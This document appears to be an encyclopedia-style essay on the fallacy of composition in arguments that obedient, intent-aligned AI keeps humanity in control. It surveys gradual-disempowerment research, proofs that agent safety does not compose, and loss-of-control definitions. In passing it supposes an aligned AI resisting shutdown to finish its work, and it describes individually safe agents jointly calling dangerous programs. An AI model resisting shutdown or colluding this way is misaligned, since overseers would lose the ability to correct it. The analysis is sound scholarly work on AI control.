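# Fallacy of composition in arguments that aligned AI keeps humanity in control

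## The argument from obedient AI to human control

The fallacy of composition is the error of concluding that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. Much AI safety research goes into alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fallacy is relevant because many supporters of this research expect humanity to stay in control of what happens if every AI system does what the people behind it want. Critics reply that obedience is a property of single systems, while control would have to belong to humans together, so humanity could have very little control even if AI systems were largely obedient. The dispute bears on how much solving the alignment problem would be worth and how much work would remain afterward.

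Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. Each AI system does what its principal intends.
2. Every principal is a human being or a human organisation.
3. Therefore humans control the outcomes that AI systems produce.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as the traveller whose assistant books a flight or the bank whose model screens loans. An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its principal wants it to do. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Intent alignment is a fairly modest standard, because an assistant that books the flight its user wants meets it even if the trip is against the user's interests or conflicts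 with the neighbours' values. An AI system is corrigible if it lets humans correct it or shut it down. An AI with intent alignment may not be corrigible, since it might try to do everything its principal wants and still resist a shutdown that would interrupt the work.

The premises describe systems one at a time. An engineer can test whether a given model follows its user, and a lawyer can find out who owns it. The conclusion is about what all the systems do together, and the argument as it stands gives no reason to think that the whole has a property because each system has it. Part of the argument's appeal is probably practical. If the inference holds, a laboratory can work on a question about the fate of civilisation one model at a time.

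### Who relies on it

Hardly anyone spells out the argument's premises and conclusion. It appears more often as a plan or slogan that substitutes control over AI systems for control over events. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to rally behind a single principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government can sensibly want that without supposing it is enough. But the principle is about control over AI systems, and a listener could easily hear it as a promise about the future as well.

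Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, comes closer to the inference. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes a "subordinate, controllable AI" that "keeps humanity in the driving seat, always", and in a shorter mission statement writes of building systems "that keep humans in control". In the longer essay, Suleyman warns that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely than safe ones, and thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. This warning is about some developers building AI that is not properly controllable, and does not cover the case in which everyone's AI is controllable but the systems interact in ways that cause trouble.

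The plan that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sketched in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is harder to classify. Altman proposes to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. The plan resembles the three-line argument with a distribution policy added, but Altman defines solved alignment as AI that acts towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", which requires much more than each system following its own principal. He also wants society to set broad bounds on what users may do and to begin discussing how to define "collective alignment". He therefore includes the collective outcome in his definition of aligned AI instead of simply inferring it from the behaviour of individual systems. He leaves open how a system that serves one user, and gives that user a lot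 of freedom, would also serve what everyone wants together.

Some of the gravest warnings about AI may rely on the same step. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", and takes this to mean that development could safely resume afterwards. That may read a lot into the word "until", since someone can believe that alignment has to come first and still expect further problems after it.

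The economist Tyler Cowen relies on ownership more than on alignment. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asks why the AI future should not be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human ownership, and predicts "checks and balances forever". Cowen argues that AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude with each other, much as rich people mostly fail to collude, and that without collusion no force is strong enough to push humans aside. Because he doubts that humans were ever in control, he concludes only that they will not lose power altogether, which is a weaker claim than line 3.

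The researcher Tom Davidson gives the most careful open defence in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson holds that if AI is very well aligned, the argument that humanity as a whole would lose power fails. He argues that even when human labour has no market value, humans will still own capital, which aligned AI can invest for them. If AIs came to earn substantial wages, humans could tax those wages at more than 50%. He adds that a few dozen people run the dominant states and the leading AI companies, and with alignment solved they would have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants to warn them of a coming catastrophe. Davidson does not see why people in that position would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves.

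Inferring "humans are in control" directly from "each AI obeys a human" is a logical mistake. Davidson adds premises about who owns capital and how easily a small number of well-informed leaders can coordinate, so a critic has to show that those premises are false or too weak. He grants that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks it quite possible that most people will lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. In that world, "humans control outcomes" would be true of only some humans, which is not what most people who hope for human control have in mind.

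### The denial

The best-known rejection of the inference is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper to which both Cowen and Davidson were replying. Its title names the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. This process does not require a coordinated bid for power by AI systems or a sudden leap in their capabilities. The proposed cause is that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, and that competition will reward the institutions that need them less. In the end state, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

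Kulveit and colleagues write in bold, in the summary on their website, that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient". A version of the paper appeared later in 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, under the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

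They refer to designers' intentions, but an AI system's principal is often a customer who had no part in designing it. They also apply the word "aligned" to whole societal systems, meaning that an economy or a state broadly produces what people prefer. The dispute is about whether an economy can be misaligned in this sense while every AI in it has intent alignment.

It is less clear how obedient AI can be before the denial fails. Davidson objects that the convincing versions of the story either assume, without saying so, that AI is somewhat misaligned, or end with a few people holding power. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, has defended the stronger claim. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Duvenaud on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, described it as the claim that humanity may lose control of its future even if AIs faithfully follow the goals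 of the groups that operate them.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into phases. Phase 1 is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. Phase 2, which begins only if Phase 1 succeeds, is finding a stable arrangement in which humans stay in control even though AI outperforms them at nearly everything. Mowshowitz expects failure in Phase 2 by default, and says it could fail without the AIs being misaligned, disobeying or misunderstanding instructions, revolting, or colluding.

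Mowshowitz also calls the premise behind Cowen's optimism, that all AI will be "owned and thus controlled by humans", plainly false. He combines two objections. The first is that many people will deliberately release AIs to act with no owner, which would falsify line 2 of the argument. The second is that owners who keep their AIs will have to stop making the decisions themselves, because those who insist on making them will lose to those who don't. Only the second objection threatens the inference, because it is consistent with both premises.

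Großmann, writing in November 2026, states the denial in its most general form: "Alignment does not compose." If developers argue that a model is safe to deploy because it is aligned, its alignment has to hold when it interacts with other aligned systems. If a group of such systems needs a separate guarantee, the guarantees for the individual models do not extend to the group. The same question arises when the group interacts with markets, laws and institutions. Großmann cites a similar statement from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which wrote in January 2026 that coordination does not naturally follow from the alignment of individual systems.

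By the autumn of 2026 the question had spread beyond the specialist literature. On 19 October CBS News published Shaun Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The rest of the headline was "may be the hardest to stop", and in the line beneath it a researcher called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A few days earlier, Gus Skorburg wrote in a personal newsletter, in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), that AI's unreliability makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now, and that the greater worry was how people would rebuild their work around AI. Such coverage is evidence of interest but has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

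### Supposing that alignment succeeds

Suppose that alignment succeeds completely. Every AI system tries to do what its principal wants and is competent enough to do it. Every system is also corrigible and has a human principal, so the ownerless AIs that Mowshowitz expects do not exist. Nothing like this is true at present, and Großmann argues that it never will be, because human intentions are too unsettled to serve as a fixed target and no general method can certify a complex system across open-ended conditions. The supposition is still useful because it rules out disobedience as the cause of any loss of control, which lets us test whether humanity stays in control when every AI system obeys.

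The supposition has to define intentions as what principals wanted when they gave their instructions. Großmann points out that if nobody specifies the relevant intention before the outcome is known, almost any harm can afterwards be called "unintended", and the system that contributed to it misaligned. A defender could then make the argument impossible to refute by replying, whenever obedient systems produced a result that their principals regretted, that the systems had not really been aligned. But this would make the first premise much more demanding. Whether an AI counted as aligned would depend on what other people's AIs were doing, so no developer could establish alignment by working on one system.

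Suppose ten freight brokers compete for the same customers. Each has an AI that negotiates and signs contracts exactly as the firm's owner intends, and a few employees who review the contracts before they take effect. One owner drops the review because customers like a quick answer, and wins business. The other nine see customers leaving and drop it too, each by a deliberate instruction that the AI follows exactly. Now no firm is faster than its rivals, and none reviews its contracts. The owners no longer understand the contracts that bind their companies. All ten would prefer the earlier arrangement, but an owner who brought back the review alone would lose customers to the other nine.

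Both premises of the argument are true of the ten firms, because each AI did what its owner intended and each owner is a human being. Yet no owner now decides whether humans review contracts in this market, and none of them wanted this result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control separately for individuals, for coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and for humanity. The brokers' case illustrates why this distinction might be useful, since each broker has full control of an AI but they have not coordinated at all as a group.

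Corrigibility does not solve the problem. Any owner can switch off their own firm's AI, but the other nine systems will go on signing contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point, borrowed from systems engineering, that components can cause harm through their interactions even when each works as designed, and that stopping one stops the wider activity only if the rest depend on it or can be interrupted too. It adds that coordinated authorisation, monitoring and shutdown procedures can keep a distributed system under effective control. For the brokers, a regulator might require the review of every firm, or the ten might sign a contract with penalties for leaving it.

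Davidson would presumably say that ten owners with truthful AI advisers would reach such an agreement quickly. Perhaps they would, since there are only ten of them, they all want the same thing, and nothing in the story prevents them from talking. But the advisers can tell them little that they do not already know. Each owner lacks assurance that the other nine will keep to a bargain, and the obedience of each AI to its own owner does not provide it. The example is invented and does not show how often real markets behave this way or how much would be at stake when they did. Still, one consistent case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone.

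## When a property of every part passes to the whole

The example of the ten freight brokers shows that the inference from obedient AI to human control can fail, but not why. Many inferences from parts to wholes are good. For example, if every tile on a roof is red, the roof is red. Logicians have tried to separate the good inferences from the bad since antiquity.

### From Aristotle to the modern fallacy

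In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle listed ways in which a bad argument can pass for a good one. One is the "combination" of words, where a sentence's meaning depends on how the listener groups its words. "A man can walk while sitting" is true if it means that a seated man still has the ability to walk, and false if it means that he can do both at once. ICAR's *Composition and Division*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, uses furniture to explain another of Aristotle's examples, about carrying things: someone who can carry the table and can carry the cupboard may be unable to carry both together. Medieval logicians called the two readings of such sentences the composed and the divided sense, as *The fallacies of composition and division in Aristotle* recounts. These are mistakes about wording, while the modern fallacy is about the properties of things, a difference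 that *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats as significant.

The modern version is closer to a passage in Aristotle's *Rhetoric* about speakers who assert of a whole what is true of its parts. His example comes from a play about Orestes, who killed his mother because she had killed his father. The speaker argues that it is right for a woman who kills her husband to die, and right for a son to avenge his father, so Orestes acted rightly in doing both. Aristotle replies that the two things together may not make a right act, and that the speaker has left out by whose hand the woman should die. Each premise is acceptable by itself, but the problem is that neither mentions that the avenger is also the woman's son.

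The English logician Richard Whately used the name "fallacy of composition" in 1826 and thought no fallacy was more common. A statement about a group is true distributively if it is true of each member separately, and collectively if it is true of the members taken together. Whately described the fallacy as inferring that a statement is true collectively because it is true distributively. "Elephants eat more than mice" is true distributively, since any elephant eats more than any mouse, but it may be false collectively, because there are so many more mice.

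In *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro finds that writers use "fallacy of composition" for three things: a shift from the distributive reading of a term (each) to the collective reading (all together), an inference from the parts of an object to the object, and an inference from the members of a group to the group. Writers also disagree about how common the fallacy is. Economists since Keynes have tended to call it the worst pitfall in their subject, while a logic textbook writer complained in 1973 that real examples were hard to find. The argument from obedient AI to human control involves both the shift between readings and the inference from members to a group.

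### A test for properties

*The fallacies of composition and division* (1999), by the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, gives the fullest test, which consists of two questions about the property.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst ask two questions about a property. The first is whether it is absolute or relative. We can tell whether something has an absolute property, such as being white, wooden or poisonous, without comparing it with anything else. A relative property, such as being heavy, cheap or big, involves a comparison or a standard. A big mouse, for example, is still a small animal. The second question is whether the property depends on how the parts are arranged. A heap of sand is only the sum of its grains, but an arbitrary collection of sentences is not a novel. They conclude that, of the four possible combinations, only a property that is both absolute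 and independent of arrangement can pass from the parts to the whole.

Green is an absolute property and doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged, so it passes from the parts to the whole. If every pea is green, the peas together are green, whether they lie on a plate or in a tin.

Being triangular is an absolute property, since we can see that a figure has three sides without comparing it to other figures. But it also depends on arrangement. Four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle, so a whole made of triangles need not be triangular. The same is true of being poisonous, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but combine to make table salt.

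Lightness does not depend on how parts are arranged, since a machine weighs the same however the mechanic assembles it. But lightness is relative to what people compare. They call aluminium parts light because the same parts in iron would weigh more, but they compare the finished machine with other machines, so a combine harvester made entirely of aluminium would still be heavy.

Being world-class is relative and also depends on how the parts are arranged. Eleven world-class footballers may form a mediocre team, because people judge teams and players by different standards and because the players have to work well together.

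A later paper, *The fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited*, keeps both criteria. Finocchiaro adds that they are at best necessary conditions. A property that doesn't meet them does not transfer to the whole automatically, but one that meets them might still fail to transfer for some other reason. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst acknowledge that the criteria can be hard to apply, because the wording rarely shows what kind of property is meant. For example, people say "under human control" about both a chatbot and an economy, and they can't tell from the phrase that the standard has changed.

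### Where control falls

Control is a relation between a controller and what is controlled, but that alone does not stop it from passing to the whole. Ownership is also a relation, and if Ann owns every part of a bicycle, she owns the bicycle. Control is unlikely to pass to the whole because it fails both halves of the test.

Control is relative because the standard for it differs between one system and many. A traveller controls a booking assistant if it books what he asks for and stops when he tells it to. Humans together control a large-scale outcome if they can steer, stop or reverse it, which is a much harder standard to meet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

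Control also depends on how the parts are arranged. Every driver in a traffic jam controls a car, but the drivers don't control the jam. Better traffic lights might clear it without changing the cars or drivers. Likewise, a rule binding all ten brokers could bring back human review of contracts without any change to their AIs. The closest of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's own examples is a government cabinet. Every minister may be very resolute, but if they want different things, the cabinet cannot reach a decision.

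So "under human control", like "world-class", does not automatically pass from the parts to the whole. To conclude that all the AIs together are under human control because each one is, a defender has to add a premise about how the systems and their principals fit together.

### The missing premise

Quantifiers, the logician's symbols for "every" and "some", show what the defender has to add. Suppose that every principal has individual control, meaning that each one determines what his or her own AI system does. Let C(h, a) mean that human h controls AI system a. The premise is then:

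∀a ∃h C(h, a)

In words, for every AI system there is a human who controls it. Let H be humans taken together, let O be the outcome that all the AI systems jointly produce, and let K(H, O) mean that H can steer, stop or reverse O. The conclusion is simply:

K(H, O)

The second line does not follow logically from the first. The premise is distributive, as it describes humans and AI systems one pair at a time, while the conclusion is collective. C and K are also different relations, since C holds between a person and a machine and K holds between a group and a state of the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that writers often blur this second difference by implying that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to influence the world, without always making clear how. The hopeful argument makes the same jump from keeping control of the systems to keeping influence over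 the world.

A related mistake is to swap the quantifiers and infer ∃h ∀a C(h, a), which means that a single human controls every AI system. This is like inferring that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. Few people who hope for human control want one person to control every AI system, and even that would not establish control over the outcome. Someone who owned ten thousand trading programs could write every instruction they followed and still be unable to predict or prevent a crash the programs caused together.

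What the argument needs is a bridging premise, an unstated claim that would make the step valid:

*If every AI system has a human who controls it, then humans together control the outcomes that those systems jointly produce.*

With this line added, the conclusion follows. In *Composition and the Cosmological Argument* (1968), the philosopher Rem B. Edwards thought we should treat all such arguments this way. He compares two examples. If every part of a chair is a certain colour, the chair is that colour; every part is brown; therefore the chair is brown. If every part of a machine weighs exactly one pound, the machine weighs exactly one pound; every part does; therefore the machine does. Both arguments are valid, and the second fails only because its first premise is false. Edwards was defending an argument for the existence of God against the charge that it commits the fallacy of composition.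 He held that once someone states the missing premise, there is no fallacy and the only question is whether the premises are true.

The bridging premise is false as a universal law because the brokers are an exception. A defender can restrict it to cases where certain conditions hold, such as effective regulation, but must then show that those conditions will hold in the world that AI produces. Logic cannot settle that question, which is about politics and economics.

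Trudy Govier asks in *Duets, Cartoons, And Tragedies* (2006) when facts about individuals let us credit their group with a belief or an attitude. A good tenor and a good soprano may sing a poor duet, because a duet depends on how they sing together. Govier thinks such attributions are easiest to justify when a group has a smaller body, such as a parliament, with authority to deliberate for it, and when most members, knowing what that body decided, do not object. Govier contrasts this with a crowd of 200,000 protesters in Paris, of whom a hundred or so start smashing windows. If nobody speaks for the crowd and its members react in no consistent way, we cannot say whether the crowd approves of the violence. The world's AI principals, who include rival companies, hostile governments and millions of private customers, are at present more like the crowd. Govier is writing about attitudes, and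 control requires more than agreement, since a parliament can decide to stop something and fail to stop it.

### The claim that alignment does not compose

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional for software agents. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system does. An agent is safe in isolation if, when it runs alone, it never calls any program from a set of dangerous ones, whatever input it receives. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but call a dangerous program when they run together. If the agents have finite memories, a computer can still check the whole system by running it. For n agents with N possible states each, this can take N^n steps, or up to 10^30 for ten agents with a thousand states each.

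*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches the same result with a simpler construction. Some capabilities require two others at once, as when logging in to an account takes both a password and a security code. Neither an agent with only the password nor one with only the code can log in, but the two together can. The paper concludes that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully engineers design each component.

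These proofs show only that safety does not always compose. One small counterexample is enough to establish that, but not to estimate how often real systems fail in this way. Neither construction includes a human principal, and both define safety as the absence of certain forbidden actions, which is narrower than human control. A whole can also be reliable when its parts are not. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of individually unreliable AI agents that behaved reliably as a group over 474 small writing and curation tasks, because its designers restricted what each agent could see so that some agents could check others. If societies can do something similar, humans might keep control of the whole even if a few of the parts disobeyed, in which case obedience in every part would be neither sufficient nor necessary for human control.

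Großmann extends the claim about composition from software to society. After arguing that alignment cannot be solved, Großmann supposes that developers have solved it and argues that society may still not be safe. The claim is part of this last stage, where Großmann offers four supporting arguments.

One argument is that AI systems change the environment in which they act. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing. When a model sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the new records lead the model to send still more police. This loop can keep reinforcing itself even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Another argument is that pieces of help that may each be permissible can together cross a threshold. A small group of hackers might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software, but an aligned AI could explain the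 architecture, interpret some logs and adapt some code, which together may make the attack feasible. Großmann also discusses experiments in which groups of models behaved badly, but admits that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Großmann answers the proposal to align whole groups of AI systems by arguing that somebody would still have to establish alignment again at each level.

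The last argument is the most important for the inference to human control, but it mainly establishes who has the burden of proof. It shows that a guarantee about each model is not yet a guarantee about the group, but not that the group will go wrong. The policing example is not really about composition, since one model and one police force are enough to start the loop. All four arguments also concern harm rather than loss of control. A city harmed by its policing software is still in control if its council can switch the software off.

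Großmann's claim in the introduction that alignment "does not generally compose" is therefore easier to defend than the later, unqualified claim that it does not compose. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), an experimental paper that Großmann cites, qualifies the claim further, concluding that alignment does not compose "by default", meaning unless someone designs the division of labour and the coordination between agents to preserve the constraints on the whole.

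Großmann also answers several opposing views. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. Großmann agrees but replies that institutions adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. Krakovna and colleagues propose designing agents to avoid side effects, for example by preserving the ability to carry out other tasks later. Großmann accepts that this can work in controlled settings but doubts that it would in an open society. Another proposal is that AI should follow principles from a fair process instead of a fixed set of values. Großmann replies that someone still has to define a fair process.

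The most important objection is that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect. Großmann answers that this assumes we can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, which is hard in a society where small changes can grow and interact. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on what we cannot foresee, and someone could accept all of it and still think that obedient AI makes the gravest dangers unlikely. Großmann still wants alignment research, as a complement to political and institutional measures.

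### How much the charge of fallacy proves

Calling an argument a fallacy of composition does not by itself prove it invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Gerald Massey, who pointed out that showing an argument has an invalid form does not prove it invalid, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. "All men are mortal; Obama is a man; so Obama is mortal" is valid, but it also has the form "P; Q; so R", which is invalid. According to Massey, the only way to prove an argument invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false. The brokers example gives a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, which is enough to show that the three-line argument is invalid as stated. It does not refute someone who had further premises in mind but did not state them.

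A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. If one argument that humans will keep control is fallacious, it doesn't follow that they will lose it. Logicians call this mistaken inference the argument from fallacy. Govier gives the example of a cookie whose visible parts are all brown. Someone who concludes that the cookie is brown is right, but Govier thinks they are right by luck. "Luck" seems harsh, since colour is one of the properties that do pass to the whole. Still, Govier is right that a true conclusion does not vindicate the general pattern of reasoning. Critics who expect humans to lose control need a separate argument about what will cause the loss.

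That argument may commit the same fallacy. Finocchiaro discusses the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued that political parties, even those with democratic aims, inevitably fall under the rule of a few people, and that a democratic society must therefore do so too. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a democratic society allows competition among its parts, which a single party does not. This competition protected the whole from a defect that every part had. Someone who argued that AI will run society because every company, ministry and newspaper will hand its decisions to AI would repeat Michels's mistake. Cowen's prediction of permanent checks and balances is in effect Dahl's reply, with AI systems and their owners in place of parties.

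It also matters whether defenders are offering a proof or a defeasible argument. A defeasible argument creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which further information can overturn. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, so Finocchiaro recommends judging arguments from parts to wholes by their inductive strength as well as their validity. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they measure an argument's strength by how probable the evidence makes the claim. On their view, two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength because of what they are about.

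The more careful defenders of human control argue in this way. Davidson gives rough odds that all humans will lose power even if alignment is solved, so he presumably doesn't think that outcome is logically impossible. Cowen makes a prediction. Politicians and company executives who speak of keeping humans in control rarely say enough to show which kind of argument they mean.

A presumption is weaker than a proof and open to challenge. Douglas Walton, another theorist of argument, attaches a set of critical questions to each common pattern of defeasible reasoning, and a bad answer cancels the presumption. For obedient AI systems, we might ask whether they affect one another, whether their principals can see the joint result in time, and whether those principals can act together to change it. The brokers could clearly see what had happened to their market, but the presumption failed in their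 case because none of them could rely on the other nine.

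## What "humanity stays in control" can mean

"Humanity will stay in control" can mean several things, and obedient AI supports some of these claims much better than others. They are easy to confuse, partly because of how plural sentences work.

"The students passed the exam" means that each student passed, so linguists call "passed the exam" a distributive predicate. "The students surrounded the building" has a collective predicate, because no single student surrounded the building. A quick test is to add "each". "The students each passed the exam" means the same as the original, but "the students each surrounded the building" is absurd.

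Many predicates, including "are in control", allow both readings. "The flat owners are in control" can mean that each owner decides what happens in their own flat or that the owners run the building together, and either can easily be true without the other.

A plural sentence can also link two groups without specifying which members go together. "Forty farmers own nine hundred cows" is true if the farmers have that many cows between them, even if some own far more than others. Linguists call this a cumulative reading, and it is the most natural reading of "humans control AI systems". On this reading, the sentence describes many pairs of a person and a machine, and does not specify what the machines do jointly.

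A statement about a group can also be true because of what a few members do. "Humans landed on the Moon in July 1969" is true, although only two men did. Similarly, "humans control outcomes" could be true even if only a few dozen officials and executives controlled outcomes and the other eight billion people had no say.

The word "humanity" can mean people collectively or each person individually, even though it is singular and sounds collective. "The class" sounds collective too, but "the class passed the exam" means that each pupil passed. "Stays" also assumes that humanity has control now, which some people deny.

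### Five readings

The ten freight brokers show how much the readings can differ. Each owner told an AI to sign contracts without human review because customers like quick answers, yet all ten would prefer to bring the review back.

| Reading | What it means | Is it true of the ten brokers? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual control | Every AI system has some human who controls it | Yes |
| Personal autonomy | Every human controls his or her own affairs | Only partly |
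| Control by some | Some humans control large-scale outcomes | No |
| Collective human control | Humans together can steer, stop or reverse those outcomes | No, unless they gain a way to bind one another |
| Satisfaction | Outcomes match what humans want, though nobody steers them | Not for the owners, perhaps for the customers |

Each owner has individual control because they wrote the instruction that their firm's AI follows and could withdraw it. If "humans control outcomes" meant only this, the argument from obedient AI would be valid, but its conclusion would do little more than repeat its premises.

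If "humanity stays in control" means that people keep their personal autonomy, the claim is partly true. An owner can still decide whether to stay in business, whom to hire and what the AI should do. But an owner who wants staff to read the firm's contracts cannot do that and also keep the customers. This reading also covers people who have no AI, such as the employees who used to review the contracts. People can have this autonomy without controlling any AI system, and controlling a perfectly obedient one doesn't guarantee it, because they can still lose their livelihood to other people's AI.

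Nobody in the example has power over the market as a whole, so there is no control by some. There would be if a regulator could impose the review on every firm, or if one owner bought the other nine firms. Neither change would require the consent of the customers or the employees, so control by some is a fairly weak goal.

Collective human control is harder to judge because "can" is ambiguous. The ten owners can already reverse the outcome in the sense that nothing physically prevents them from all restoring the review on the same morning. But in that sense humans can also end any war or bank run, since it would stop if everyone taking part stopped. Collective human control therefore has to mean an ability that people can actually exercise with the institutions they have. The owners lack this ability because none of them can count on the other nine to act.

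Satisfaction depends on whose wishes count. The owners dislike the outcome, but their customers get the quick answers they wanted. Suppose the unreviewed contracts turned out to work well, and the owners no longer missed the review. The outcome would then suit everyone, but if the owners came to dislike it again, they would have no more power to change it than before.

### Three tests of control

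Three questions help distinguish human control from a run of good results: whether the outcome would change if humans wanted it to, whether they could learn that it needed changing, and whether they could reverse it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to "set and get goals", where a goal must be something that one could plausibly achieve and that would not happen anyway. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though everyone wants it, because the sun would rise anyway. A lottery winner also gets what they wanted without controlling the draw, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery.

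The paper builds on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. It separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that the entity uses to reach it. In a heated house, for example, the occupant is the entity and the thermostat and boiler are the system. The paper lists four requirements for control:

- The entity can set goals and later change them.
- The system runs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, as when a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the boiler.
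- The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. A small boiler lacks it on a very cold night.
- The goals of the system's parts fit well enough with its overall goal and with one another.

One test is whether the outcome would change if humans wanted it to, which covers the link between goals and results. The brokers fail this test even though they are unanimous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats a group that cannot "come together" to choose goals as having lost the ability to set them. This describes the ten owners well, because they share a wish but have no body that could adopt it as a goal and act on it.

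Larger groups are rarely unanimous, so the test also has to specify which humans must want the change. If the outcome changes only when a few powerful people want it to, then only some humans are in control. For humans to be in control collectively, the outcome must also change when people broadly want it to, even if those few don't. Whether "broadly" means a bare majority or something more is a political question that the definition can't settle.

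Getting what they want is poor evidence that people are in control, because AI can change what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of recommender systems that radicalise social media users and so replace their earlier goals with worse ones. If AI talked people into liking whatever happened, they might never discover that they could no longer change it.

The sensing test is whether people could learn that an outcome needed changing. The owners know that nobody reviews contracts any more, but as a result they might not learn of a bad clause in all of them until it cost them money. The truthful AI advisers that Davidson expects leaders to have would help a lot with this test, though less with the other two.

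Reversing an outcome may be harder than steering what comes next. If the ten owners signed a binding agreement to restore the review, it would cover future contracts, but existing contracts would still bind their firms, and the former reviewers might have found other work. Requisite variety also matters here, because a regulator with six inspectors could not read every contract that ten AIs signed in a day, although it could perhaps require the AIs to sign fewer.

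Control also comes in degrees and at different levels. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, an entity can lose control of something minor and keep control of what matters more. Defenders of the hopeful argument can fairly reply that humans might hand over thousands of small decisions and keep the few they care about most. On the paper's account, humans don't even need direct control over AI systems to keep control of what they care about. But controlling AI systems isn't enough either, because humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when fake evidence made with AI swamps the courts.

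The framework does not cover game-theoretic situations, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. These are left to further work. The brokers' problem is one of them, so the framework can identify what the ten owners lack, but it does not explain why ten sensible people would fail to supply it.

### What official and research texts claim

Most definitions of "loss of control" concern control over AI systems, not over the things people want from the world, such as a reliable food supply. These definitions matter in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess loss-of-control risks.

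The most prominent definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Loss of control occurs, under this definition, when at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could recover control only at extreme cost, if at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition.

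There is no loss of control in this sense when every AI system is under somebody's control, apart from lapses that someone could easily correct. This is individual control, or ∀a ∃h C(h, a) in the earlier notation. By this definition, the ten brokers have not lost control.

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and treat labour markets and human autonomy separately as systemic risks. This is not a fallacy, because they define one danger without implying that avoiding it would leave humanity in control. A reader would commit the fallacy by taking a low probability of "loss of control" to mean a high probability that humanity stays in control. The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Tom Davidson, one of that paper's more careful critics.

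*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* favours the definition because it limits the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. That seems doubtful, since the definition does not mention the amount of harm. An AI that nobody could afford to bring back under control would count even if it did little damage, while a catastrophe that obedient AIs caused together would not. Still, a narrow definition makes sense for people planning emergency responses, who need to know which system to stop.

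*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a looser definition, which covers AI systems that come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control" and includes cases of "passively ceding control". The brokers arguably ceded control passively when they dropped the review one after another. But the definition is still about AI systems, and each owner can still switch off their firm's AI. "Human control" could mean control by some human or by humans together.

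Kulveit and colleagues are clearly concerned with more than individual control. They define disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which means that humanity lacks collective control. It also seems to mean that not even some humans have control, because they consider the possibility that power passes from humans to AI systems, not merely to a small group of people.

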